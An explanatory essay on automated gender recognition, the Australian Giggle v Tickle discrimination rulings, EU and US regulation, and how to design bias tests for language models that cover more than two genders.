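Australia's Sex Discrimination Act has prohibited discrimination based on gender identity since 2013. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, or because of a characteristic that people with that attribute generally have or that others associate with them. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that disadvantages people with the attribute.

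In August 2024, Bromwich found that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like cisgender women in their photographs, which put transgender women at a disadvantage. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle's lawyers had not proved that Grover knew Tickle was transgender. He concluded from the evidence that Grover had probably taken her for a man. He awarded Tickle A$10,000.

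Both sides appealed, and on 15 May 2026 three judges of the same court ruled for Tickle. In its summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia identified two acts of direct discrimination. Grover and her company had excluded Tickle because of her appearance in the selfie, then refused to readmit her for the same reason. The Act defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance, so a decision based on how a transgender woman looked could be direct discrimination.

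The judges also held that Grover could be liable without knowing that Tickle was transgender. Otherwise, a business could remove someone because of their appearance and escape liability by saying that it had never asked whether they were transgender. VGSO's *Full Federal Court hands down landmark decision on gender identity discrimination* (2026), an article by the state of Victoria's government solicitors, reports that two of the judges went further than Bromwich on the facts, concluding that Grover had recognised the characteristics of a transgender woman in the photograph.

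The result also depended on whom the court compared Tickle with. Giggle argued for a cisgender man, whom the app would also have excluded. By that comparison, she was treated no worse. The judges instead compared her with a cisgender woman, who would have kept her access. They reasoned that comparing her with a man would repeat the discrimination she was complaining about.

They doubled the damages to A$20,000. Sprintlaw's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* breaks this into A$12,000 for the discrimination and A$8,000 in aggravated damages. The aggravated damages reflected Grover's conduct, including her public comments about Tickle during the case.

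The ruling may also help cisgender people. Equality Australia, an LGBTIQ+ rights group that intervened in the appeal, explains in its *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026) that the protection extends to people such as masculine-looking lesbians who are treated badly because of their appearance. Ruth could presumably rely on the ruling if an Australian app removed her because she looked like a man.

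No court has decided what would have happened if the software had rejected Tickle. If direct discrimination required knowing that a person is transgender, automated rejections would have been very hard to challenge on that ground, because software has no such knowledge. The appeal judges removed that requirement, but the acts they found unlawful were carried out by people.

### The case for a female-only app

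Grover testified that the idea for Giggle came from trauma therapy after sexual abuse, where she learned the value of a support network. She wanted women to have a place online without men, so that they could avoid the harassment, stalking and unwanted sexual pictures they get elsewhere. Fourteen women, most of them app users, gave written evidence about the importance of female-only spaces. Most made clear they meant spaces for people who were female at birth.

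In a submission for Giggle, the writer Helen Joyce argued that female-only spaces protect women from assault and give them privacy and dignity. She defines "female" by sex, so she argued that a space that admits transgender women is no longer female-only. Grover takes the same view. She wrote in 2020 that she had at first wanted to admit transgender women who had "transitioned", but by about June that year Giggle had decided to admit none.

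Giggle mainly argued that the app was a "special measure", a step towards real equality between men and women that the Act permits even though it treats the sexes differently. Bromwich accepted that this argument might well have succeeded against a cisgender man who complained of sex discrimination. But Tickle complained of gender identity discrimination, and both courts held that a measure to help women relative to men was no defence to that. According to Equality Australia, the appeal judges warned that Giggle's reading of the Act would also let a women's service exclude lesbians.

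Law and Religion Australia raises a serious objection to this, pointing out that Parliament wrote that a special measure does not count as discrimination under any of several listed sections, including the one on gender identity. The appeal judges acknowledged that their reading of the text was not the most natural one. Grover's company, Giggle for Girls, says in its fundraising appeal, *Reclaim sex based rights for women and girls*, that the judgment effectively nullifies the protection of female-only spaces.

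Whichever side is right about the law, a selfie was a poor way to apply Giggle's rule. Grover described the software as "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day in perceiving sex". People usually get this right, but a rule based on sex at birth also has to classify the exceptions correctly. The check admitted Tickle, whom Grover wanted to exclude. It could also have rejected Ruth, whom Grover wanted to include. Daniel was female at birth and so met Grover's definition of a woman, but has a beard and would almost certainly have been rejected.

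### The limits of the ruling

The appeal judges stressed that they were interpreting an Act of Parliament and had no power to act on their own views about whether it was desirable. They also noted that the case concerned only one form of discrimination, that nobody had argued that any of the Act's general exemptions applied, and that operators can apply for an exemption.

Equality Australia notes that one of those exemptions covers services that "can only be provided to members of one sex", and that the judges did not consider how it applies to transgender people. Others cover competitive sport and religious bodies. The judges also did not have to decide the legal status of transgender people who have had no medical treatment. A women's refuge could therefore raise arguments that Giggle did not.

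Giggle then asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, for permission to appeal. The High Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026) records that six justices dealt with the application on 10 September 2026. They refused it because they saw no reason to doubt the appeal judges' reading of the section on special measures, according to their reasons as quoted by Law and Religion Australia, which opposes the outcome. Such a refusal is not a binding precedent, and this one did not address the meaning of "sex", so the High Court could still take up that question in another case.

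Parliament could also change the law. VGSO reports that two senior politicians in the opposition Coalition have suggested adding a definition of biological sex to the Act if the Coalition wins the next election. That would bring the Act closer to the British position after the *For Women Scotland* ruling.

### Describing people to blind users

None of Hamidi and colleagues' participants could think of a benefit from the software, but blind people who use screen readers might benefit. They hear a description of each picture, and software can write the description when nobody else has. A sighted guest who looks at a wedding photograph will usually form an impression of who is a man and who is a woman. A blind guest can get that impression if the description is "a man and a woman beside a cake" instead of "two people beside a cake", but the more specific description may be wrong about one of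 them.

For the 2021 study *"It's Complicated"*, Cynthia Bennett and colleagues interviewed screen-reader users who were also non-binary, transgender or people of colour, and who could therefore be harmed both by missing information and by a wrong description of themselves. They discuss when a person's gender matters to the listener and how to describe appearance with more care, but don't settle on one rule for every picture. In the same year, Margot Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's automatic descriptions with those museums write by hand, and concluded that there was no easy way to avoid the dilemma.

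If the person in the picture wrote a caption, that is the best source. Otherwise, software can describe what is visible. "A person with short hair in a dark suit" is accurate for Ruth, though a listener may reasonably want to know what a sighted viewer would assume. "Someone who looks like a man" is an honest answer to that question, but it could upset Ruth if she heard it. A setting that lets listeners choose how much detail they get seems sensible. A mistake here at least does not deny anyone access to anything.

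### Companies that withdrew the labels

In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would no longer predict gender. It closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to adapt.

Microsoft withdrew its labels for age, hair, facial hair and make-up at the same time, even though Scheuerman and colleagues had recommended labels of that kind as a replacement for gender. For accessibility, it kept the features available to Seeing AI, its own app for blind people. Microsoft evidently accepted using a label to describe a picture to one person, but not offering the same label as a general product.

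Two large companies stopped selling gender predictions, but that did not make the labels hard to get. Amazon still sells them, with the advice described earlier about how to use them. Even if it stopped, a developer could ask a general vision-language model to guess a person's gender.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers "biometric categorisation", which means using data such as a person's face to assign them to a category. Its preamble gives sex as one such category. Three levels of the Act's rules might apply.

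| Rule | Does it cover gender? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring certain traits | No | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Arguable | 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to inform people | Yes, with exceptions | 2 August 2026 |

The ban covers software that uses biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender or being transgender.

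The Act is less clear on whether gender recognition is high-risk. Its list of high-risk systems includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". EU equality law protects people from discrimination based on sex, which suggests that gender recognition belongs on the list. But the preamble explains this entry by referring to the special categories in EU data protection law, which do not include sex or gender. A company could therefore argue that its system is not high-risk even if a regulator says it is. The high-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force from that July postponed them to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

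In the meantime, an organisation that runs such software generally has to tell people about it. There are exceptions for some police uses, and the Act's definition leaves out features that are a technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter for trying on glasses. The advertising screen that one interviewee remembered would need a notice, which would let Ruth avoid the screen but would not correct the software's guess about her.

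The Act also classifies software by its purpose. A program that sorts job applicants is high-risk because it affects employment, whether or not it guesses their gender.

### US federal policy since 2025

In the United States, by contrast, the January 2025 executive order on "gender ideology" defines sex as biological, unchangeable, and either male or female. It requires federal forms that ask for a person's sex to offer only those two options and not to ask about gender identity. Agencies have since removed gender-identity questions from federal surveys.

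This affects anyone who builds a bias test, because a researcher who recruits extra transgender people needs to know their true share of the population to weight the results. Removing the question on gender identity does not make the data on sex any cleaner, though supporters of the order can fairly say that giving the sex field a single meaning does. Sullivan's review defines sex much as the order does, and still recommends recording both sex and gender identity.

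A second order, from July 2025 and on "woke AI", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. "Transgenderism" is among the concepts the order lists as objectionable. The order governs federal purchasing and does not stop companies from testing how their models treat transgender people, but those that hope to sell to the government may be less willing to publish the results.

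### Letting people correct the label

Like some of the interviewees, Quaresmini and Zanotti observe that you can correct a person who misgenders you. They propose giving users of automatic gender recognition the same chance to correct a mistake. They do not defend the technology, but they doubt that a complete ban is feasible.

The program guesses gender from a photograph, displays its guess and invites the user to enter "man", "woman" or "non-binary" if the guess is wrong. The user's answer overrides the guess, unless the user enters nothing within five seconds or types something that is not on the list. An agender person who entered "agender" would therefore get the original label back. Developers could add more options, which would solve that problem for some people, or they could have the program ask again.

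Suppose a shop's app classifies 10,000 customers, of whom 50 are transgender men, 50 are transgender women, and the rest are cisgender, half of them men and half women. The example leaves out non-binary people, who would all need to correct the label because the prototype learned from pictures labelled only male or female. At the error rates from the 2019 test on Instagram photographs, the app would mislabel about 21 of the transgender customers and 203 of the cisgender ones. Cisgender people would therefore make about nine in ten of the corrections. If a quarter of the 224 did not correct the label within the five seconds, 56 would be stuck with the wrong one.

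A company that kept both the app's guess and the customer's correction would also have a rough list of people who are more likely than average to be transgender. In this example, 1 per cent of all customers are transgender, compared with about 9 per cent (21 of 224) of those who disagree with the label. The company could avoid creating such a list by deleting the guesses.

Quaresmini and Zanotti expect the program to get better at recognising non-binary people as some users agree to share their pictures and corrections. This is hard to reconcile with their argument against inferring gender from a face. Robin, who looks like many cisgender men, would have to keep correcting the program.

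They also suggest how the usefulness of such a system might change over time:

U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

Here A is the system's accuracy, L is how incomplete its list of labels is, and U is its usefulness. If accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while incompleteness rises from 0.10 to 0.12, A/L falls from 9 to about 7.9, so the system becomes less useful. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this relationship. It also leaves out whether people can live with the result, which their proposal is meant to improve.

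The obvious objection, which Quaresmini and Zanotti raise themselves, is that the app could simply ask.

| Approach | What the person has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Nothing | People may never find out about a wrong label |
| Guess and allow correction | Notice the label and respond in time | Silence counts as agreement |
| Ask | Answer a question | Some people will not want to answer, or will answer falsely |
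| Record nothing | Nothing | Nobody can check whether the service treats groups differently |

If a system can let people correct its guess about their gender, it is almost always better to ask them instead, since both need a screen and a cooperative user. Asking needs no photograph, and nobody has to start by reading a wrong guess about themselves. The question shouldn't force a choice between male and female, though. One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees described surveys that do this as "terrible". Letting people correct a guess makes more sense for existing systems that their owners refuse to give up.

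Companies often don't need to know a customer's gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti give the example of an online clothes shop that sends customers to the men's or women's section. It could instead show links to both and let customers choose. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a case about the French railway company SNCF, which required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket. The court held that a company does not need this information to sell a train journey or to write to its customers politely. In March 2025, it ruled that people can have an inaccurate record of their gender corrected, and that authorities cannot insist on proof of surgery.

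An employer or bank that needs to check for unequal treatment can ask people their gender in a separate, voluntary survey and keep the answers from whoever makes the decisions.

Quaresmini and Zanotti would not allow the software to decide who gets a service or a discount, even with corrections. This rules out the ticket machine and Giggle. It also removes the worry that a man could claim to be a woman for a cheaper fare, because there would be no discount to gain. But it leaves the operator of a women-only service without a way to check who is joining, and asking users their gender would not have settled the dispute over Tickle. Giggle's terms already required users to be female. Tickle's birth certificate recorded her as female, but Grover did not accept that a birth certificate could change whether someone was female.

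## How to design a test that covers more than two genders

Roxanne Tickle found out how the Giggle app treated transgender women when she lost access to it. Developers can look for such failures before release by giving a model inputs that differ only in a person's gender and comparing the results. They first have to make several choices, in order, because each one limits the options for the next. The table shows these choices for a language model that reads job applications and recommends people for interview.

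| Step | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm | Some applicants get fewer interviews than equally qualified applicants |
| 2. Decide whether identity, expression or perception matters to it | Identity, if the application discloses it, and perceived gender, if there is a photograph |
| 3. Choose the terms with the people they describe | Ask transgender and non-binary jobseekers what their applications reveal |
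| 4. Write the prompts | Make applications that are identical except for those details |
| 5. Fix the score | Count interview recommendations for every group, by a rule set in advance |
| 6. Check the result with those people | Ask whether the gaps match their experience and what the test left out |

### Naming the harm

A test needs a more specific target than "gender bias", because the harm determines which information about gender is relevant. A test of whether a model uses the wrong pronouns for people needs their stated pronouns, but no photographs. If a model rates job candidates on how professional they look in recorded interviews, their gender expression and perceived gender matter, and the model may never receive their stated identity.

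A test that varies only gender identity can miss discrimination based on how people look. *More than 60% of gender-nonconforming employees report experiencing discrimination or harassment* (2026) describes a survey by the Williams Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. Among cisgender employees who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer, 62 per cent of the gender-nonconforming ones said they had experienced discrimination or harassment at work because of their sexual orientation, compared with 41 per cent of the others. A test that compared only cisgender with transgender people would have put both groups in the same category. The survey doesn't prove that appearance caused the difference, but it is a good reason to vary appearance in a test.

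### Why a third term is not enough

Adding "non-binary person" to "man" and "woman" gives Robin a category, but it does not help Daniel and Lewis, who are transgender men, or Ruth, a cisgender woman whom strangers take for a man.

Adding "transgender person" as the third term would be worse. It would separate Daniel from other men and group him with transgender women, although a model may treat transgender men and transgender women very differently. The terms "transgender man" and "transgender woman" avoid this, because researchers can compare each with "man" and "woman" and also with "cisgender man" and "cisgender woman". If the researchers publish a separate result for each term, readers who define men and women by sex can group the results differently.

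A reasonable minimum for a test of identity is therefore six terms: "man", "woman", "transgender man", "transgender woman", "non-binary person" and one more specific non-binary term, such as "agender person". None of them distinguishes Ruth from other women. It is better to do that by describing what she is wearing than by calling her a "gender-nonconforming woman", which is accurate but would test how the model reacts to a label that hardly anyone uses in a job application.

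### Nine combinations of identity and clothing

Suppose each application includes a short description of the applicant's profile picture. The researchers use three identities and three kinds of presentation, and count how often the model recommends an interview. These percentages are invented. A test of "man" against "woman" would include only the two in bold.

| | No clothing mentioned | Suit | Dress |
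|---|---|---|---|
| Man | **60** | 64 | 30 |
| Woman | **60** | 52 | 62 |
| Non-binary person | 48 | 46 | 34 |

The two-term test shows no gap. Adding the third term but not the clothes shows a gap of 12 percentage points. The largest gap in the grid is 34 points, between a man in a suit and a man in a dress.

Testing clothes separately from identity would also have missed this. Wearing a dress instead of a suit lowers the model's recommendation rate for men by 34 percentage points and raises it for women by 10. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on another. Averaging over the three identities hides the interaction and shows only a 12-point drop, from 54 per cent for applicants in suits to 42 per cent for those in dresses.

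Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations to test. In *Evaluating Transgender Candidates*, Baum (2026) asked American survey respondents to rate fictional candidates for Congress who varied in transgender identity (two versions), visible gender presentation (four) and campaign issues (two), which makes 16 combinations. Respondents rated transgender candidates lower than otherwise identical cisgender ones, and presentation had a separate effect. Adding race or age would have at least doubled the number of combinations, so researchers have to choose the factors that are relevant to the harm they named.

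Test designers also have to choose the clothes carefully. Many women wear suits to work, so a suit on a woman is a much weaker cue of gender nonconformity than a dress on a man. For a non-binary person, no garment is obviously the conforming one.

### The German hiring experiment

An experiment on real employers shows how much a test can miss if it varies only one thing. In *Visibility as Vulnerability*, Eames (2025) registered a study of hiring discrimination against transgender women in Germany, where applicants usually include a photograph. She sent two invented applications to each of 5,011 job postings. One gave no sign that the woman applying was transgender. The other disclosed a change from a male to a female name, included a photograph with masculine features, or did both.

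Assigned Media's *Journal Club* (2026) explains how the applications conveyed this. German jobseekers often attach reference letters from former employers, which can be years old and hard to replace, so a letter with a male name revealed the applicant's history. For the photographs, Eames edited computer-generated faces to look more masculine. She counted a response as positive if the employer offered an interview, asked for more information or asked the applicant to get in touch.

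*Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance* (Dolan, 2026) reported in October that disclosure and masculine features each reduced positive responses by about 10 per cent, and together by 32 per cent. *We Have Evidence that Passability is the Gateway to Economic Freedom* (The Data Driven Trans Doc, 2026) gives the response rates for three of the four groups, and the fourth can be calculated from Dolan's 32 per cent.

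| | Feminine photograph | Masculine photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No male former name | 47.6% | 43.0% |
| Male former name | 43.5% | About 32.4% |

If each signal independently removed a tenth of the responses, both together would remove 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). The real drop was much larger. Separately, the signals reduced the rate by 4.6 and 4.1 percentage points, so the expected rate with both is 38.9 per cent, about 6.5 points above the real one. With groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 4 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

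The excess looks smaller on a stricter measure, whether applicants got an interview. Assigned Media reports that applicants were 13 per cent less likely to get one after disclosure alone, 28 per cent less likely with both disclosure and masculine features, and 17.1 per cent less likely overall. If the overall figure is an average across the three groups, masculine features alone reduced the chance by about 10 per cent, and the two separate effects would predict a combined drop of about 22 per cent, compared with the reported 28 per cent.

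An employer who saw a masculine face and no former name may have assumed that the applicant was a masculine-looking cisgender woman. That group's 43.0 per cent is therefore also evidence about how employers might treat Ruth.

The experiment concerned transgender women and human employers in one country, and a language model may not combine the signals the same way. But researchers could give a model the same four kinds of application. If they varied only the former name and used feminine photographs throughout, they might find a modest penalty and miss the applicants who fare worst.

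### Choosing terms with the people they describe

Researchers who choose all the terms themselves tend to choose ones they already know. Felkner and colleagues avoided this by building WinoQueer from a survey of LGBTQ+ people. For the Dutch version, Beuk and Spanakis had four LGBTQ+ native speakers read all 177 translated phrases before the wider survey began. Based on their comments, Beuk and Spanakis removed six phrases, including "are groomers" and "are snowflakes", which had no natural Dutch equivalent.

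Between six and nine survey respondents then judged whether each remaining stereotype was familiar in the Netherlands. Beuk and Spanakis dropped those that fewer than 30 per cent recognised, not counting respondents who were unsure. With six definite answers, one "yes" is 17 per cent and two are 33 per cent, so a single respondent could decide whether a stereotype stayed. Beuk and Spanakis also accepted stereotypes that respondents volunteered, without asking others whether they recognised them, and acknowledge that this is weaker evidence.

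Consultation should cover the neutral and positive wording too. Hirsch and colleagues took both the positive and the negative words in their association test from a list of prejudices they compiled in consultation with transgender people. Each identity also needs more than one phrase. Mandal and colleagues' xMCAS score uses only one, so any oddity in that phrase affects the whole group's result.

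### Writing the prompts

The prompts should be identical except for the detail under test. Changing "he" to "they" also changes the verb, but stating the identity once and writing "the applicant" everywhere else avoids this problem.

Models can respond differently to small changes in wording, so each comparison needs several versions. Hirsch and colleagues chose at random among three wordings of their instructions. A thousand sentences made from one template all share its quirks, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand varied sentences would be.

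It also helps if the prompt does not make the purpose of the test obvious. When Hirsch and colleagues asked models directly whether cisgender and transgender patients should get equal treatment, every model answered yes, but most then favoured one group when allocating appointments. A reference letter with an old name, like those in the German experiment, is a more realistic way to disclose an identity than the sentence "I am a transgender woman".

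For image generators, Zhang and colleagues already have most of a suitable design. They used 480 prompts that each named a gender and an item of clothing, such as "A man in boots standing on a skateboard". Adding versions with "a non-binary person" would bring the total to 720. CLIP's similarity scores were poor at detecting the clothes in the pictures, but they got better results by training a small classifier for each item on captions that mentioned it.

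### Scoring every term

For a test based on word probabilities, Srinivasan and Bisk's association score works for any number of terms if researchers keep the neutral baseline. In the earlier example, "purse" scored −2.08 for "non-binary person" because it was only an eighth as probable after that term as after "person".

Some or all of that could be due to the rarity of "non-binary". To find out, researchers can calculate the same score for control words that have no particular link with gender, such as "newspaper" and "bottle", and subtract the average:

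adjusted S(E, t) = S(E, t) − the average of S(N, t) over all control words N

where E is the word under test and t is the gender term.

Suppose the control words are, on average, a sixth as probable after "non-binary person" as after "person". Their score is ln(1/6), or −1.79, so the adjusted score for "purse" is only −0.29. Most of the gap then comes from the model's general difficulty with the phrase rather than from purses in particular. If the control words were equally probable after both phrases, the adjusted score would stay at −2.08, and the phrase's rarity would be a poor explanation for the gap.

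A second control replaces the gender term with an equally rare phrase of the same form, perhaps "left-handed person". If that phrase lowers the probability of "purse" just as much, the cause is probably the rarity of the phrase. Researchers should also publish the unadjusted scores, because a model that handles "non-binary person" badly in every sentence has a fault that its users will notice.

They should also publish the score for every term and the largest gap between any two terms. Suppose the adjusted scores for "reliable" are 0.10 for "man", 0.05 for "woman", −0.30 for "transgender man", −0.45 for "transgender woman", −0.20 for "non-binary person" and −0.25 for "agender person". The gap between "man" and "woman" is 0.05, but the largest gap, between "man" and "transgender woman", is 0.55.

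The largest gap between scores tends to grow with the number of terms, even when a model treats everyone alike. If the scores differ only by random error, the expected gap is 1.13 times the standard error with two terms and 2.53 times with six. Researchers can allow for this by shuffling the gender labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the observed one.

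Test designers should set the scoring rule before they have results. Eames filed her analysis plan the day before the German experiment started. She had planned 9,000 pairs of applications and ended with 5,011, but the registry shows that she filed an amendment on sample size in August 2025, before she stopped sending applications. Benchmark makers rarely have an outside record like this, though they could easily create one.

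### Fifteen comparisons instead of one

A comparison of "man" with "woman" involves one pair. Six terms give 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and each is another chance to mistake noise for bias. With the usual threshold, a test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists. Over 15 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95^15 = 0.54

These pairs are not independent, because each term appears in five of them, and the true figure is about 37 per cent. That is still far too high for a test meant to report the largest gap.

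The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent equally among the comparisons, so each pair gets a threshold of 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent, but a gap has to be about one and a half times as large to count as significant. Holm's method has the same 5 per cent limit and can detect slightly more gaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

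Testing fewer comparisons helps more. If the researchers care about three comparisons ("transgender man" with "man", "transgender woman" with "woman", and "non-binary person" with "person"), they can name these in advance and test each at a significance level of 1.67 per cent. They can still publish the other results, labelled as exploratory. The nine-cell grid has 36 pairs, and repeating it for 40 objects would make 1,440, so some selection is unavoidable.

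### Checking the result

A statistically significant gap may be harmless, and some harmful statements don't sound insulting. Dutch respondents rated "are creative" and "are survivors" as not at all offensive. Beuk and Spanakis point out that "are survivors" can still do damage by imposing one story on everybody. Offensiveness scores alone would not reveal this.

People who help check a test's results need the power to change the test. *Partizipative Entwicklung einer Telemedizinplattform* (Buspavanich, 2026) examined a German telemedicine project that had a board of four transgender and gender-diverse people. The project reached stage six on a nine-stage scale of participation, which means the board had a partial say in decisions. The members found the collaboration open and appreciative but saw room for improvement in communication, transparency and their actual influence. For a bias test,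 real influence could mean letting such a board remove a term or add a comparison before publication. Four people cannot speak for every transgender and non-binary person, so a wider survey should accompany the board's check.

### The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) introduces one of the broadest existing measures and applies it to 22 language models. The measure covers 11 groups of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, such as "xe" and "thon". The index is the plain average of seven components, multiplied by 100. Each component is meant to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

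| Component | What it compares across pronouns | A faulty model that could score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender diversity recognition | How often the model keeps to the pronoun in the prompt | One that is right 10% of the time for every pronoun |
| Sentiment neutrality | How positive its continuations are | One that is equally gloomy about everyone |
| Non-toxicity | How toxic its continuations are | One that is equally abusive to everyone |
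| Counterfactual fairness | Whether the continuations have similar meanings | One whose continuations are only loosely alike |
| Stereotypical association | Which pronouns it gives a friend with a certain trait | One that picks pronouns at random |
| Occupational fairness | Which pronouns it gives a friend with a certain job | One that picks pronouns at random |
| Performance equality | How many maths problems it solves | One that is equally bad at maths for everyone |

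The recognition and performance components share a formula:

score = 1 / (1 + CV), where CV = standard deviation of the accuracies / their mean

Shan and colleagues write that the recognition score reflects accuracy as well as consistency, but a model with equal accuracy on every pronoun gets a CV of 0 and a score of 1, however low that accuracy is. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time for "he" and "she", 90 per cent for "they" and 30 per cent for each neopronoun would score about 0.63. It would rank below a model that was right 10 per cent of the time for every pronoun, despite being more accurate on all of them.

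The sentiment and toxicity components each equal 1 minus the average distance between a pronoun's score and the mean for all 11 pronouns. This can hide one badly treated group. If the continuations score 0.8 for sentiment with ten of the pronouns and 0.2 with the eleventh, the component is still 0.90. The largest gap between any two pronouns, 0.6 in this case, shows the problem much better.

Counterfactual fairness is the share of paired continuations whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. This threshold is lenient, so the component would detect a change of subject more readily than a change of tone.

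The stereotype and occupation components are the hardest to defend. The model continues sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", and its score is

1 − the average over all prompts of the sum of (O − 1/G)²

where O is the share of answers with a given pronoun and G is the number of pronoun groups. Shan and colleagues left out "they" here because most models use it so often that it would skew the results, which leaves ten groups. For a perfect score, a model would have to use neopronouns in eight out of ten answers. One that split its answers evenly between "he" and "she" would score 0.6, and one that always wrote "he" would score 0.1, although the paper gives 0 as the minimum. "They" is arguably the best pronoun for a friend of unknown gender, and a model gets no credit for using it.

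The maths component is the most original. It uses 100 word problems, each in 11 versions with different pronouns. It doesn't require deciding what a fair distribution of pronouns would be, because a person's pronoun should not affect the answer. At 90 per cent accuracy, the margin of error for one pronoun is about 6 percentage points, but comparisons between pronouns are more precise because they use the same problems.

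Averaging the components can hide a low score on one of them. A model that scores 0.95 on six components and 0.25 on recognition gets 85 overall. Shan and colleagues publish the component scores, which are more useful than the index. But even these provide little information about transgender men and women, because the index varies only pronouns. Daniel, who uses "he", is therefore in the same group as cisgender men.

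### Grammar and identities that do not translate

A test that works in English may not work in another language. In Finnish, where "he" and "she" are the same word, researchers have replaced the pronouns with words such as "man" and "woman" or with gendered first names, according to *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*. These replacements make it possible to compare genders again, but a name also suggests age, class and ethnicity.

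In French, changing the gender of a noun can also change the adjective. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" could become "Les femmes sont bavardes" and "Les hommes sont bavards", where both words differ. A French benchmark instead uses "parlent à tort et à travers" (roughly, "talk all over the place"), which is the same for women and men. This kind of paraphrase is even more useful in sentences about non-binary people, because it avoids new spellings such as "bavard·e·s", which a tokenizer would probably split into fragments.

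The neutral baseline can also skew results in languages with grammatical gender. The French "personne" and the Spanish "persona" are grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender, so if they appear more strongly linked with women, grammar may be the reason. Researchers can use several baselines, including a grammatically masculine one such as the French "individu", and check whether the results change.

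Stereotypes also vary between countries. The French benchmark dropped items linking queer people with the colour pink and with cooking, because its makers found no such stereotypes in France. The survey has data on cultural adaptation for 124 benchmarks. For 45 of them, the makers explained how they had handled cultural differences. For another 65, they involved local people but did not document what they had changed. The remaining 14 had no cultural adaptation.

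Some identities have no English equivalent. Hijras in South Asia, for example, belong to communities with their own households, teachers and ceremonial roles. Some call themselves transgender women, but a test that used a Hindi translation of "transgender woman" could miss prejudices specific to hijras. One project described in the survey held workshops with women in rural India to collect sentences that expressed local ideas about gender. Similar workshops with hijras could collect terms and stereotypes that translators might miss.

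### Three objections

The list of gender terms has no natural end, and a test that keeps adding them becomes hard to run and to compare with earlier versions. More terms also make the statistics harder, since 12 terms give 66 pairs, and dividing a 5 per cent significance level among them leaves less than 0.08 per cent for each. Comparing each term only with the baseline keeps the number of comparisons at 12. A benchmark could also have a fixed core of terms for comparison over time and a second set that its makers revise with the people the terms describe. Any missing term is then a known limit of the test.

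Small groups give noisy results, mainly in tests that use photographs. Generated faces, like those in the German experiment, reduce the need to recruit people, but they can convey only perceived gender. A small set of generated faces can also skew the results. Eames started from 30 faces, and sending more applications would not have cancelled out their peculiarities. When a group's margin of error is wide, researchers should publish it with the result instead of dropping the group.

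The most difficult objection is that naming groups may reinforce stereotypes about them. Many of the sentences in the Dutch benchmark are insults, and a developer could accidentally include them in a model's training data. The grid above treats a dress as a sign that the wearer is a woman, which some people would reject. Researchers can limit the damage by restricting access to the most offensive sentences and by not treating any way of dressing as typical of non-binary people. But leaving the groups out would not remove the stereotypes from models that have already learned them.

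### Measuring the outcome directly

Association scores are only indirect evidence of how a model will treat someone. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* cites research that found a weak correlation between such scores and models' behaviour in practical tasks, but Hirsch and colleagues cite a study by Bai and others that found word associations correlated with discriminatory choices between two candidates. Because the evidence is divided, researchers should measure models' decisions directly whenever they can.

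Hiring experiments can cover more than two genders. *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring* (Eames, 2025) varied the sex suggested by an applicant's first name and whether the applicant listed "they/them" pronouns. Disclosing the pronouns reduced positive responses by 5.4 to 5.5 percentage points, according to the University of Toronto's *pronoun disclosure and discrimination on the job search*. Applicants with male and female names faced similar discrimination for being non-binary, but the discrimination was worse for those whose sex was also in the minority in the occupation. The outcome is easy to interpret because it is simply whether an employer responds.

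These experiments still include gender in the input because a test of unequal treatment needs groups to compare. Other tests can leave gender out. The tests of stated pronouns described earlier only compare one pronoun with another, and a test of face detection can count missed faces by hairstyle, make-up, head covering and lighting.

Tests of a model's medical decisions often need facts about patients' bodies instead of their gender. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 3 70B passed over a transgender patient for a transvaginal ultrasound, on the assumption that gender-affirming care had removed the need for one. A better test of clinical accuracy would state each patient's symptoms and which organs they have, and a doctor would decide in advance who should be seen first. The score would be the share of appointments that the model gave to the right patient. Running the same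 cases again with the patients' gender identities added would show whether that information led the model to change a correct answer.
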